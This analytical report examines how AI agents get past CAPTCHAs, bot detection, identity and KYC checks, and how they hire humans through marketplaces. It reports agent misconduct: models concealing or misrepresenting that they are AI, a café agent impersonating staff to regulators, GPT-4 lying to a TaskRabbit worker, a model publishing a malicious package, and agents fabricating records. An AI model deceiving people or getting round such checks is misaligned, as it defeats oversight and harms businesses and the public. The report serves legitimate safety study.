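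*An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests by researchers in Bern in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten picture-rotation puzzles, taking 67 seconds. Another test showed a more specific weakness, as models could correctly describe the ring they were supposed to click but mostly couldn't give its position precisely enough to hit it. Song and colleagues saw the same problem in the middle-ranking models they tested. The remaining gap therefore looks less likely to last, because agents also need precise clicking for ordinary office work, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

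Specialised systems solve CAPTCHAs better than general-purpose models do. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study whose solver reached 85.4% accuracy across 16 types of puzzle and improved with use. The study also simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator changed its defences every month, and the solver recovered each time. General-purpose agents' scores are therefore a poor guide to what someone trying to pass many CAPTCHAs could achieve.

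### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Once software can solve a CAPTCHA, a correct answer is no longer good evidence that the visitor is human. Many sites therefore also look at how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. These checks can run throughout the visit and don't need a puzzle.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether agents can still be identified by their behaviour. They built a website that recorded everything its visitors did and set three tasks on it, which were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the visitor from behavioural measurements, technical details of the browser and computer, or both.

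F1 scores range from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, largely because several agents running on the same kind of computer looked identical. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone. People moved the mouse in continuous paths and typed slowly and unevenly, while the agents did neither.

That near-perfect figure applies to tasks the classifier had seen in training. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Much of this drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a shop than mistaking an agent for a person. Adding browser details restored the score to at least 0.93. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on a handful of test machines, so some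 of that recovery may come from differences between the machines.

The test was also too small to rule out wrongly flagging 1% or 2% of people, because the researchers kept only about a fifth of the visits for testing, roughly 110 of them human. At those rates, a retailer with 100,000 visitors a day would be challenging 1,000 to 2,000 real customers. Detection based on behaviour alone was also slow. It took about three minutes to reach its full accuracy, and most of the agents finished their tasks within that time. With browser details added, one minute was enough.

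Websites may not yet be using these signals well. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free service, and six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The exception, Manus, is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid products might do better.

Part of the problem may be that older detectors sort visitors into only two categories, people and conventional bots. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained detectors of this kind and tested them on 1,025 sessions of Claude operating a browser. Three detectors classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, while a fourth classified them all as bots. Adding "agent" as a third category eliminated the errors in every run. However, the human data came from people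 solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude did ordinary tasks such as filling in forms, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

The telltale signs in that study came from the automation software Claude used to control the browser, not from the model's reasoning. They remained after the researchers tried several ways to disguise the mouse movements, but an agent that controls the browser differently might not leave them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found distinct mouse and keyboard patterns across agents, and linked them to how each agent reads and operates a page. The overall mouse and keyboard activity of one agent, Skyvern, looked human, though Wang and colleagues had detected it with more detailed measurements.

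Agents can weaken this evidence considerably by imitating human input. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested the classifier from *FP-Agent* on browsers with and without imitated human input. The classifier labelled no sessions human when the browsers used their default input, but labelled all 30 sessions human in each of two set-ups when imitation was added. Behaviour therefore still distinguishes people from agents that don't try to hide, probably including most shopping assistants, but it offers much less protection against someone who wants an agent to pass as a person.

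### Agents that conceal what they are

A simpler approach is to require users to state whether they are AI systems and block those that say they are. RAND, a US research organisation, tested similar barriers in biological design tools, where the concern is that agents could help non-experts use advanced tools to cause harm. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) concluded that the barriers did not work against current agents, largely because several leading models misrepresented or concealed that they were AI systems.

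The study involved scientific software and no purchases, so it doesn't show how often an agent would deceive a shop. It does undermine any check that relies on an agent to tell the truth. The card networks' signatures avoid this weakness, but only for registered agents.

### Identity checks in tests of self-replication

The best-known tests involving know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from research on self-replication, an AI model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. A model trying to do this would need money and rented computing power, so it would face some of the same account and payment checks as an agent buying goods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the RepliBench benchmark to measure each skill that self-replication requires.

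The first results from *RepliBench*, published by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in April 2025, cover five models and 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could rent and set up cloud computers, but the paper reports that they "struggle to pass KYC checks". The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of nine.

Those percentages overstate how reliably the model succeeds, because they measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time scores above 50% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This is a reasonable test of whether a model has a skill at all, but a poor forecast of how it would do at a bank, which might well notice ten applications from the same source and become more suspicious with each one.

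AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best on the early stages of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

The 60% figure combines scores on different skills, so it does not measure how often models pass KYC checks. A model could score zero on one of the 11 evaluations and still reach 60% overall by averaging 66% on the other ten. The figure therefore does not show how much, if at all, models have improved at KYC checks since April 2025. It also predates the models of 2026, so it probably understates their general ability to complete this kind of task.

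An accident provides some evidence from the real internet. Anthropic describes a cybersecurity exercise in which a configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access that its instructions said it didn't have. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and needed an email address to open an account. To register one, it tried to pay for a phone number, but failed. It still registered a PyPI account and published the package, which 15 systems installed.

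The phone check delayed the model but did not prevent the outcome. This is weaker evidence about banks, because a KYC check has to establish who someone is, and phone and email checks only show that they can receive a message. The exercise also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

### What simulated checks leave out

AISI warns that its tasks simplify real actions, and that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside the test. For KYC, the tasks leave out some of the checks that banks rely on most. A bank can send a doubtful document to a fraud team, who may ask for another one, telephone the applicant or compare the application with earlier frauds. Passing a fixed test is weak evidence that an agent could cope with an investigator who can keep asking questions.

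Account history is also hard to simulate. A new customer has no record of ordinary spending, and a bank or shop can keep limits low until one builds up. The bank or shop can also reconsider its decision months later, when a payment bounces or the real owner of a stolen identity complains, whereas a benchmark usually marks the task as passed or failed within hours. Since US banks may finish verifying a customer after opening the account, an agent might open a real account but lose it before paying for anything.

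An agent faces no consequences for failing a benchmark, but a failed attempt in real use could lead to a closed account, a report to the authorities or a police visit to whoever is running the agent. The prospect of prison deters many human fraudsters, but an agent acting without its principal's knowledge might make attempts that a cautious person would not.

Simulations can also make the agent's task harder than it would be in practice. An agent spending from its principal's existing account never faces the KYC check, so its score on a simulated check is irrelevant to whether the order goes through.

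## Observed deployments of AI agents that shop and run businesses

The best-documented cases of agents spending real money come from small businesses that Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, set up for them to run. Shopping assistants such as Meta's Muse place far more orders, for people who already have accounts and cards. In both settings, a person or company had dealt with the bank before the agent started. The deployments therefore provide evidence about the later steps of an order and how well agents handle money once they have it.

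### Project Vend

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the chat service Slack to deal with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

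Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Andon's staff restocked the shop. No outside supplier had to decide whether to accept an order from an AI agent, so this first phase provides no evidence about how suppliers screen customers.

Claudius lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. But it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. An agent's own refusal is a barrier that comes before any of the seller's checks. These refusals are weak evidence that the barrier is strong, because the requests came from Anthropic employees trying to make the model misbehave, and a differently trained agent might have agreed.

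The shop did much better in its second phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely ended and that Claudius expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a browser for comparing real suppliers and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would have to check with a human before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and resolved disputes with customers.

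Claudius had a poor sense of what the law allowed. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. An agent could similarly order something its principal may not lawfully buy, without either of them intending to break the law, and only the seller's checks could then stop the sale.

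Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Retail Customer Experience, the reporters talked the agent into giving products away and buying a PlayStation and a live fish. They influenced these purchases without having access to the shop's money, so an identity check on the account holder would not have caught this.

### A shop in San Francisco

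In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna. Luna had a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card, but according to Moneywise, Andon's operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna interviewed and chose two full-time workers. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

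Luna's purchases were legal, ordinary and often excessive. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a boutique selling games, tote bags and books about AI. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders and mistakes in the staff schedule within the first two weeks.

By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the rest would last about seven and a half months, but the lease has well over two years left. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors, while the clerks do the physical work. Luna has repeatedly asked them to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster.

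### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge of it. Mona got further with outside organisations than Claudius had. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it set up electricity and internet contracts and got permits for food handling and outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Two baristas, whom Mona found through job sites, made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

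Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Its basic instructions, as Daily Sabah describes them, were to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details, none of which called for false names. Mona already knew its employees' names from managing them, so it did not need to steal anyone's documents. An email signed by a member of staff looks normal to an official, so a check that relies on such emails is weak against an agent inside a real business.

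The café's losses came mainly from setup costs and bad ordering. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. For one of them, a barista gave up part of a day off to meet a 5 a.m. delivery. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. In November, it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and Mona's computing costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

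An agent can manage a business badly and still obtain goods. The café had no use for the eggs and tomatoes, but the suppliers accepted the orders and delivered them. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated orders to Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Older orders dropped out of the window, so Mona placed new ones without taking them into account. This limit is a serious handicap for an agent running a café for months, but it matters much less for a single delivery.

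### How independent these agents were

Some of the publicity credited the agents with things people did. *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast page on Komando.com, says Luna used its $100,000 to sign a lease, but Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told *USA Today* that the company had to sign it. In August, headlines such as Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) said Luna had fired an employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had also forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

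The table shows how the work was divided.

| | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's office | Anthropic's offices | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Money | The agent tracked a balance; customers paid through Venmo | The agent could collect payments but not make them | Company card and $100,000 | $21,000 budget |
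| Suppliers | Andon Labs, posing as a wholesaler | Outside suppliers | Outside suppliers | Outside suppliers |
| Control over purchases | Andon Labs handled every order | A human checked first | Andon staff approved significant purchases | Mona placed orders itself |
| Physical work | Andon staff | Andon staff and helpers in each office | Clerks | Baristas |

Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That seems inconsistent with humans approving large purchases, though Luna may well make most of the small ones alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that nobody pre-approved the agent's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and lists a bank account among its tools.

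The post was a reply to commenters on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. It contained examples instead of logs. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, even if the agent has no reason to lie. Claudius once said it had visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract, and its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

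Outside observers were less impressed. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI holding a checklist. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. The company does have a service to sell, Pion, which it announced in September and which gives agents email, phone, banking and a browser so that they can run other people's organisations. But Andon has also published many embarrassing failures, which makes its accounts more believable than ordinary advertising.

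The strongest evidence of autonomy is for office work. Agents found suppliers, negotiated, placed orders, applied for permits and chose staff, usually by email or through a website. People signed the leases, provided the money and handled the goods. The café's wholesalers and the city's officials dealt with a business that had premises, a company behind it and someone to open the door at 5 a.m., so it is much harder to say whether they would have dealt with an agent that had none of these. Luna's post mentions vendors who stopped replying, but that may not be because the buyer was an agent, since vendors also ignore human buyers.

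An agent without a cooperative principal would also have to find its own money. Only the vending business became regularly profitable, and it depended on helpers in each office. The shop and the café both lost money while running on 2026 models. Retail therefore looks like a poor way for an agent to fund itself for now, but that would not stop an agent that had obtained money some other way and needed to make only one purchase.

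### Shopping agents with millions of users

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and it had passed 20 million downloads by the end of November. According to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), Muse can browse, choose a product and check out for its user. The user is an ordinary consumer who supplies the money and delivery address and receives the parcel.

The best figures on actual orders come from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that tracks completed orders at the merchants it serves. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse placed 51% of agents' orders at those merchants in the week to 22 November, ahead of Grok with 24% and ChatGPT with 22%. Its average order over 90 days was $219, consistent with Birch's average of more than $200. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) puts the average agent order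 in Black Friday week at $229, against roughly $100 for a direct purchase. Agents' orders were 115 times their level a year earlier.

*Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security, another company that monitors online traffic, attributed about 70% of agents' retail activity to Muse at the peak of the same shopping week. That figure measures activity rather than orders. Muse may browse more than its rivals for each purchase, or the two companies may be monitoring different shops.

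These numbers are strong evidence that ordinary retail checks let through agents acting for established customers. They are weaker evidence of how often the checks refuse an agent, because Forter counts only completed orders. They also don't separate orders that a user confirmed at the last step from orders that the agent finished alone, which the account holder might not notice. Sataua reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, so many users probably want to approve purchases themselves.

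Muse is also more restricted than a person with a browser. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only items in Meta's catalogue qualify for checkout inside the chat, and that Muse searches at most three web stores per request. Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, according to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026). Meta and the retailers presumably set these limits for commercial reasons, but the limits probably also keep Muse away from most specialist suppliers, whose goods matter most for physical harm. An agent running on its user's own computer would not have these limits.

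### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Retailers can try to keep agents out. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaints that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping on the site worse and created privacy risks. Amazon also objected that Perplexity was concealing the assistant. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, but Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's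 injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then brought it back disguised as the ordinary Chrome browser.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal. It overturned the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents.

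The ruling depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant therefore cannot work wholly independently. The court decided that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief arguing for this outcome, welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

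The case went back to the district court, so Amazon has not lost it, and the company says it remains confident. Retail Insight Network reports that the appeals court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule for AI agents or for liability under other laws. Amazon might still win on a fuller record, or on a different claim such as breach of its terms of service. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers, nevertheless call the decision an early and influential guide to retailers' legal options.

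For now, at least in the Ninth Circuit, a developer does not clearly break the federal Act when its undeclared agent helps a user shop on a site that has forbidden the tool. This is more favourable to such agents than Amazon wanted. Retailers therefore depend more on recognising agents by their behaviour, and developers have one less reason to register with the card networks. The position is also consistent with how contract law treats an agent's order, since both focus on the person using the software.

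The court's reasoning is much less helpful to an agent that acts without a user. Comet's assistant worked in a customer's browser and account, at the customer's request. If a company ran an agent on its own servers and let it decide what to buy, Amazon would have a stronger argument that the company itself was using the site without permission.

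## Marketplace measurements of people paid to do what an agent cannot

An agent that fails a check may still get past it by paying a person to help. Businesses sold this kind of help long before AI agents could shop, and researchers have measured some of the markets in detail.

### Paid CAPTCHA solving

A CAPTCHA admits any human who solves it, even for somebody else. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight services that sold human solutions. A customer's software sent the puzzle to the service, which passed it to a worker and returned the worker's answer. The researchers sent most of the services a puzzle every five minutes for about four months. Half the answers came back within 14 seconds, and seven of the eight services got 86% to 89% of their answers right.

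Services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles, but the more expensive ones were only slightly more accurate. The $20 service had a median error rate of 11.3%, compared with 12.4% for one that charged $1. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about $0.75, as the work moved to countries with lower wages. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 puzzle-solving program with 30% accuracy would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than paying people, and a website could change its puzzles long before that.

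Many websites have since started checking how visitors behave as well as what they answer, but the price has barely changed. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found services charging $1 to $4 per 1,000 of the newer tests. Over 92 days, they recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% of the requests concerned Twitter, where most customers were trying to create bot accounts.

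At those prices, a CAPTCHA adds less than half a cent to the cost of an order. Someone opening a million accounts would pay $1,000 to $4,000, so CAPTCHAs deter mass abuse better than they deter a single purchase. An agent's unaided benchmark score therefore matters much less if the agent has money and an account with a solving service.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known case of an AI model hiring a person, the model's task was to get such an account. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, ran the test on GPT-4, and it became famous through the model's 2023 system card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the evaluators arranged much of the episode, which is usually retold as GPT-4 pretending to have poor eyesight so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd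 jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it at a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, and made allowances when its commands were unclear.

GPT-4 did the rest of the hiring. It wrote the task description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes. The blogger thinkingaides points out in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that this completed the original assignment before the worker had asked anything about robots.

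The well-known exchange began when GPT-4 tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA. It planned to have another copy of itself solve the puzzle, but the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one and then asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a second CAPTCHA. By the time GPT-4 had left a review and a tip, the CAPTCHA had expired, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

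The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could recruit and instruct a worker. The lie also seems to have been the model's own idea, although the evaluators had given it a false name to use. But the evaluators also provided the account and the card, so the model did not have to pass the harder checks itself. ARC Evals later stopped helping agents that got stuck. The test also involved only one worker, who was friendly, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to suspicious requests.

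### A marketplace built for agents

RentAHuman lets an agent hire people without a researcher acting for it. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The requester posts a task and picks one of the people who apply. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the platform holds the payment in escrow while the work is under way. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and receives cryptocurrency, a transfer through the payment company Stripe, or platform credits.

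People signed up for RentAHuman very quickly. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its homepage put the number of profiles at more than 787,000 in early December, so growth seems to have slowed sharply. Registration is a poor measure of who is available. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the platform claimed over 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

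The amount of work on offer is easy to overstate too. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads in February. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*) downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, although the homepage showed a total of 12,049. A single listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places in total, so the homepage total was probably the number of places.

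### Who posted the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar used account identifiers to work out how each listing reached the site. People or software posted 204 listings through the ordinary website. Another 52 came through the platform's programming interface (API), which lets software post tasks directly, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. These 99 programmatic posts made up 32.7% of the 303 listings.

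A person can make a programmatic post without an autonomous agent, either by writing a short script that uses the API or by telling an AI assistant exactly what to post and approving the result. An agent can also use the ordinary website through a browser, and its listing then looks like a human's. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound on programmatic activity, but the share posted by autonomous agents could be higher or lower than that.

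The timing and wording of some posts showed signs of automation. Among programmatic posts, 41.8% of consecutive listings appeared less than a minute apart, compared with 16.7% on the website. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some posts reused near-identical titles, and some asked for results at an address that only software on the poster's own computer could read. These signs make manual posting unlikely for the busiest accounts, but a conventional script could produce all of them without an AI model deciding what to ask for.

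A few listings look more like an agent's own work. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot body, writing in the first person as the robot, though a human could have written that listing as a joke.

### Six classes of abuse

Two coders independently judged whether each of the 303 listings was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. Their agreement on relevance was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they still disagreed after discussing a listing, they treated it as harmless.

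| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 |

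The account and referral listings matter most for purchasing, because they offered money for the use of a person's identity. One offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform. Others offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who registered with an exchange and completed its KYC check.

Reconnaissance is the largest class, but much of it looks mild. Seven of the 12 listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The coders also flagged a request to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A more worrying listing asked someone to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

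In Mehta and Deshkumar's pricing analysis, the median price for all listings, abusive or not, is $25, excluding two joke listings priced at about $1 million. Their abstract presents $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but most kinds of abuse cost less, as the table shows.

The number of abusive listings is also uncertain. The six classes contain 35 listings, or 12% of the total, but a later part of the paper gives 51, or 17%, without explaining the difference. Both shares are lower than the roughly 30% found among jobs on the ordinary freelance site Freelancer.com in earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar. The studies define abuse differently, but RentAHuman does not look unusually bad. The agent running the Stockholm café found its baristas through ordinary job sites, so an agent that can use a browser does not need a specialised marketplace to hire people.

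The count of 51 comes from a test of seven simple screening rules, based on features such as account-creation keywords, requests to communicate outside the platform, and large numbers of cheap places. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of which was harmless. They would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after coding the same 303 listings, left obvious spam out of the count of false alarms, and confirmed two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. A poster who knew the rules could also avoid some of them. Even so, the test suggests that early abusers made little effort to hide and that simple screening would have caught many of them. The platform left up listings that openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords.

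### Why so few places were filled

Requesters filled very few of the 12,049 places they advertised. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown of hires implies that 295 were filled, or 2.4%, but their table of results by channel gives a fill rate of 0.8%. They also give two different totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Whichever figures are right, there were at least 100 applications for every filled place.

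The fill rate is low partly because it counts places rather than listings. A social media campaign offering 500 places at $1 each adds 500 to the total, even if its owner never meant to fill them all. The share of listings that found workers is a better guide for an agent that needs one person for one errand. Requesters had assigned 39 of the 303 listings to workers and partly filled another nine, or about 16% in total. The marketplace was also only two weeks old, and more than half of the listings were still open.

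Some requesters may have got the work without recording a hire. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot, and got no reply or payment. Mehta and Deshkumar think this practice is widespread, but they tested for it only once, and a requester can also close a listing because nobody suitable applied.

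Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that within a week, people looking for remote work had filled the task board with advertisements for themselves instead of tasks. Posts placed through MCP had the lowest fill rate, at 0.3%, compared with 1.1% for posts on the website, so agents and scripts were even less likely than other requesters to complete a hire.

### What requesters wanted by May

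In a later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined what listings required of workers. A search of three marketplaces on 31 May found 980 records on RentAHuman, one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. Removing promotions, offers of services and posts that requested no action left a main sample of 779 task listings. Two coders checked each listing for 13 kinds of requirement, and a third person settled disagreements.

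Of the 779 listings, 48.5% required action in the physical world. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had counted only 14 on-site listings. Demand for physical work may have grown, but the definitions also differ, since a worker can do a physical task, such as photographing an object at home, without travelling to a particular site.

Requesters often wanted proof that exposed the worker. Of the listings, 37.1% required photographs, 30.9% required proof of identity, and 10.3% required evidence of a purchase, receipt or account balance. "Proof of identity" means any marker that identifies the individual worker, not necessarily a passport. Providing it does not help the worker learn who is hiring.

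The site labeled 72 of the listings as linked to an agent or bot. Of these, 75.0% included physical action, compared with 44.7% of listings with a human label. This fits the idea that agents hire people mainly for what software cannot do, but YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis. The labels are unverified, and the 72 listings came from only 20 display names and included a large share of research fieldwork.

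Requesters or the platform had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. YeckehZaare did not measure whether anyone completed the work, so a cancelled listing does not necessarily mean a failed task. RentAHuman's rivals offer a clearer sign of weak demand. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

### The platform since then

By December, RentAHuman was advertising sign campaigns, design comparisons, user testing and data collection alongside general errands. These services seem aimed at human marketing and research teams at least as much as at autonomous agents. The company had sounded more ambitious earlier in the year. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month.

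On its homepage, the platform now tells requesters to check a worker's profile verification and to review the proof before releasing payment. Both measures protect the requester. It is unclear whether the platform has also started to screen tasks or verify requesters. A badge alone would not be enough, because in February several of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar considered abusive carried the platform's "certified" badge.

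### Whether cheap labour removes the physical barrier

Semafor links RentAHuman to an old worry in AI safety, that a system without a body could do harm by paying people to act for it. The price of labour is not much of an obstacle, since an agent with $25 to spend can attract dozens of applicants. RentAHuman's homepage gives parcel collection as an example task.

Getting the errand done is harder. Landes describes how a $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts two days that a *WIRED* reporter, Reece Rogers, spent looking for work on the site. He took a job putting up flyers, but his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and then the flyers weren't ready. Some errands have succeeded, such as when an agent noticed that a convention was running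 low on beer and paid someone to deliver more.

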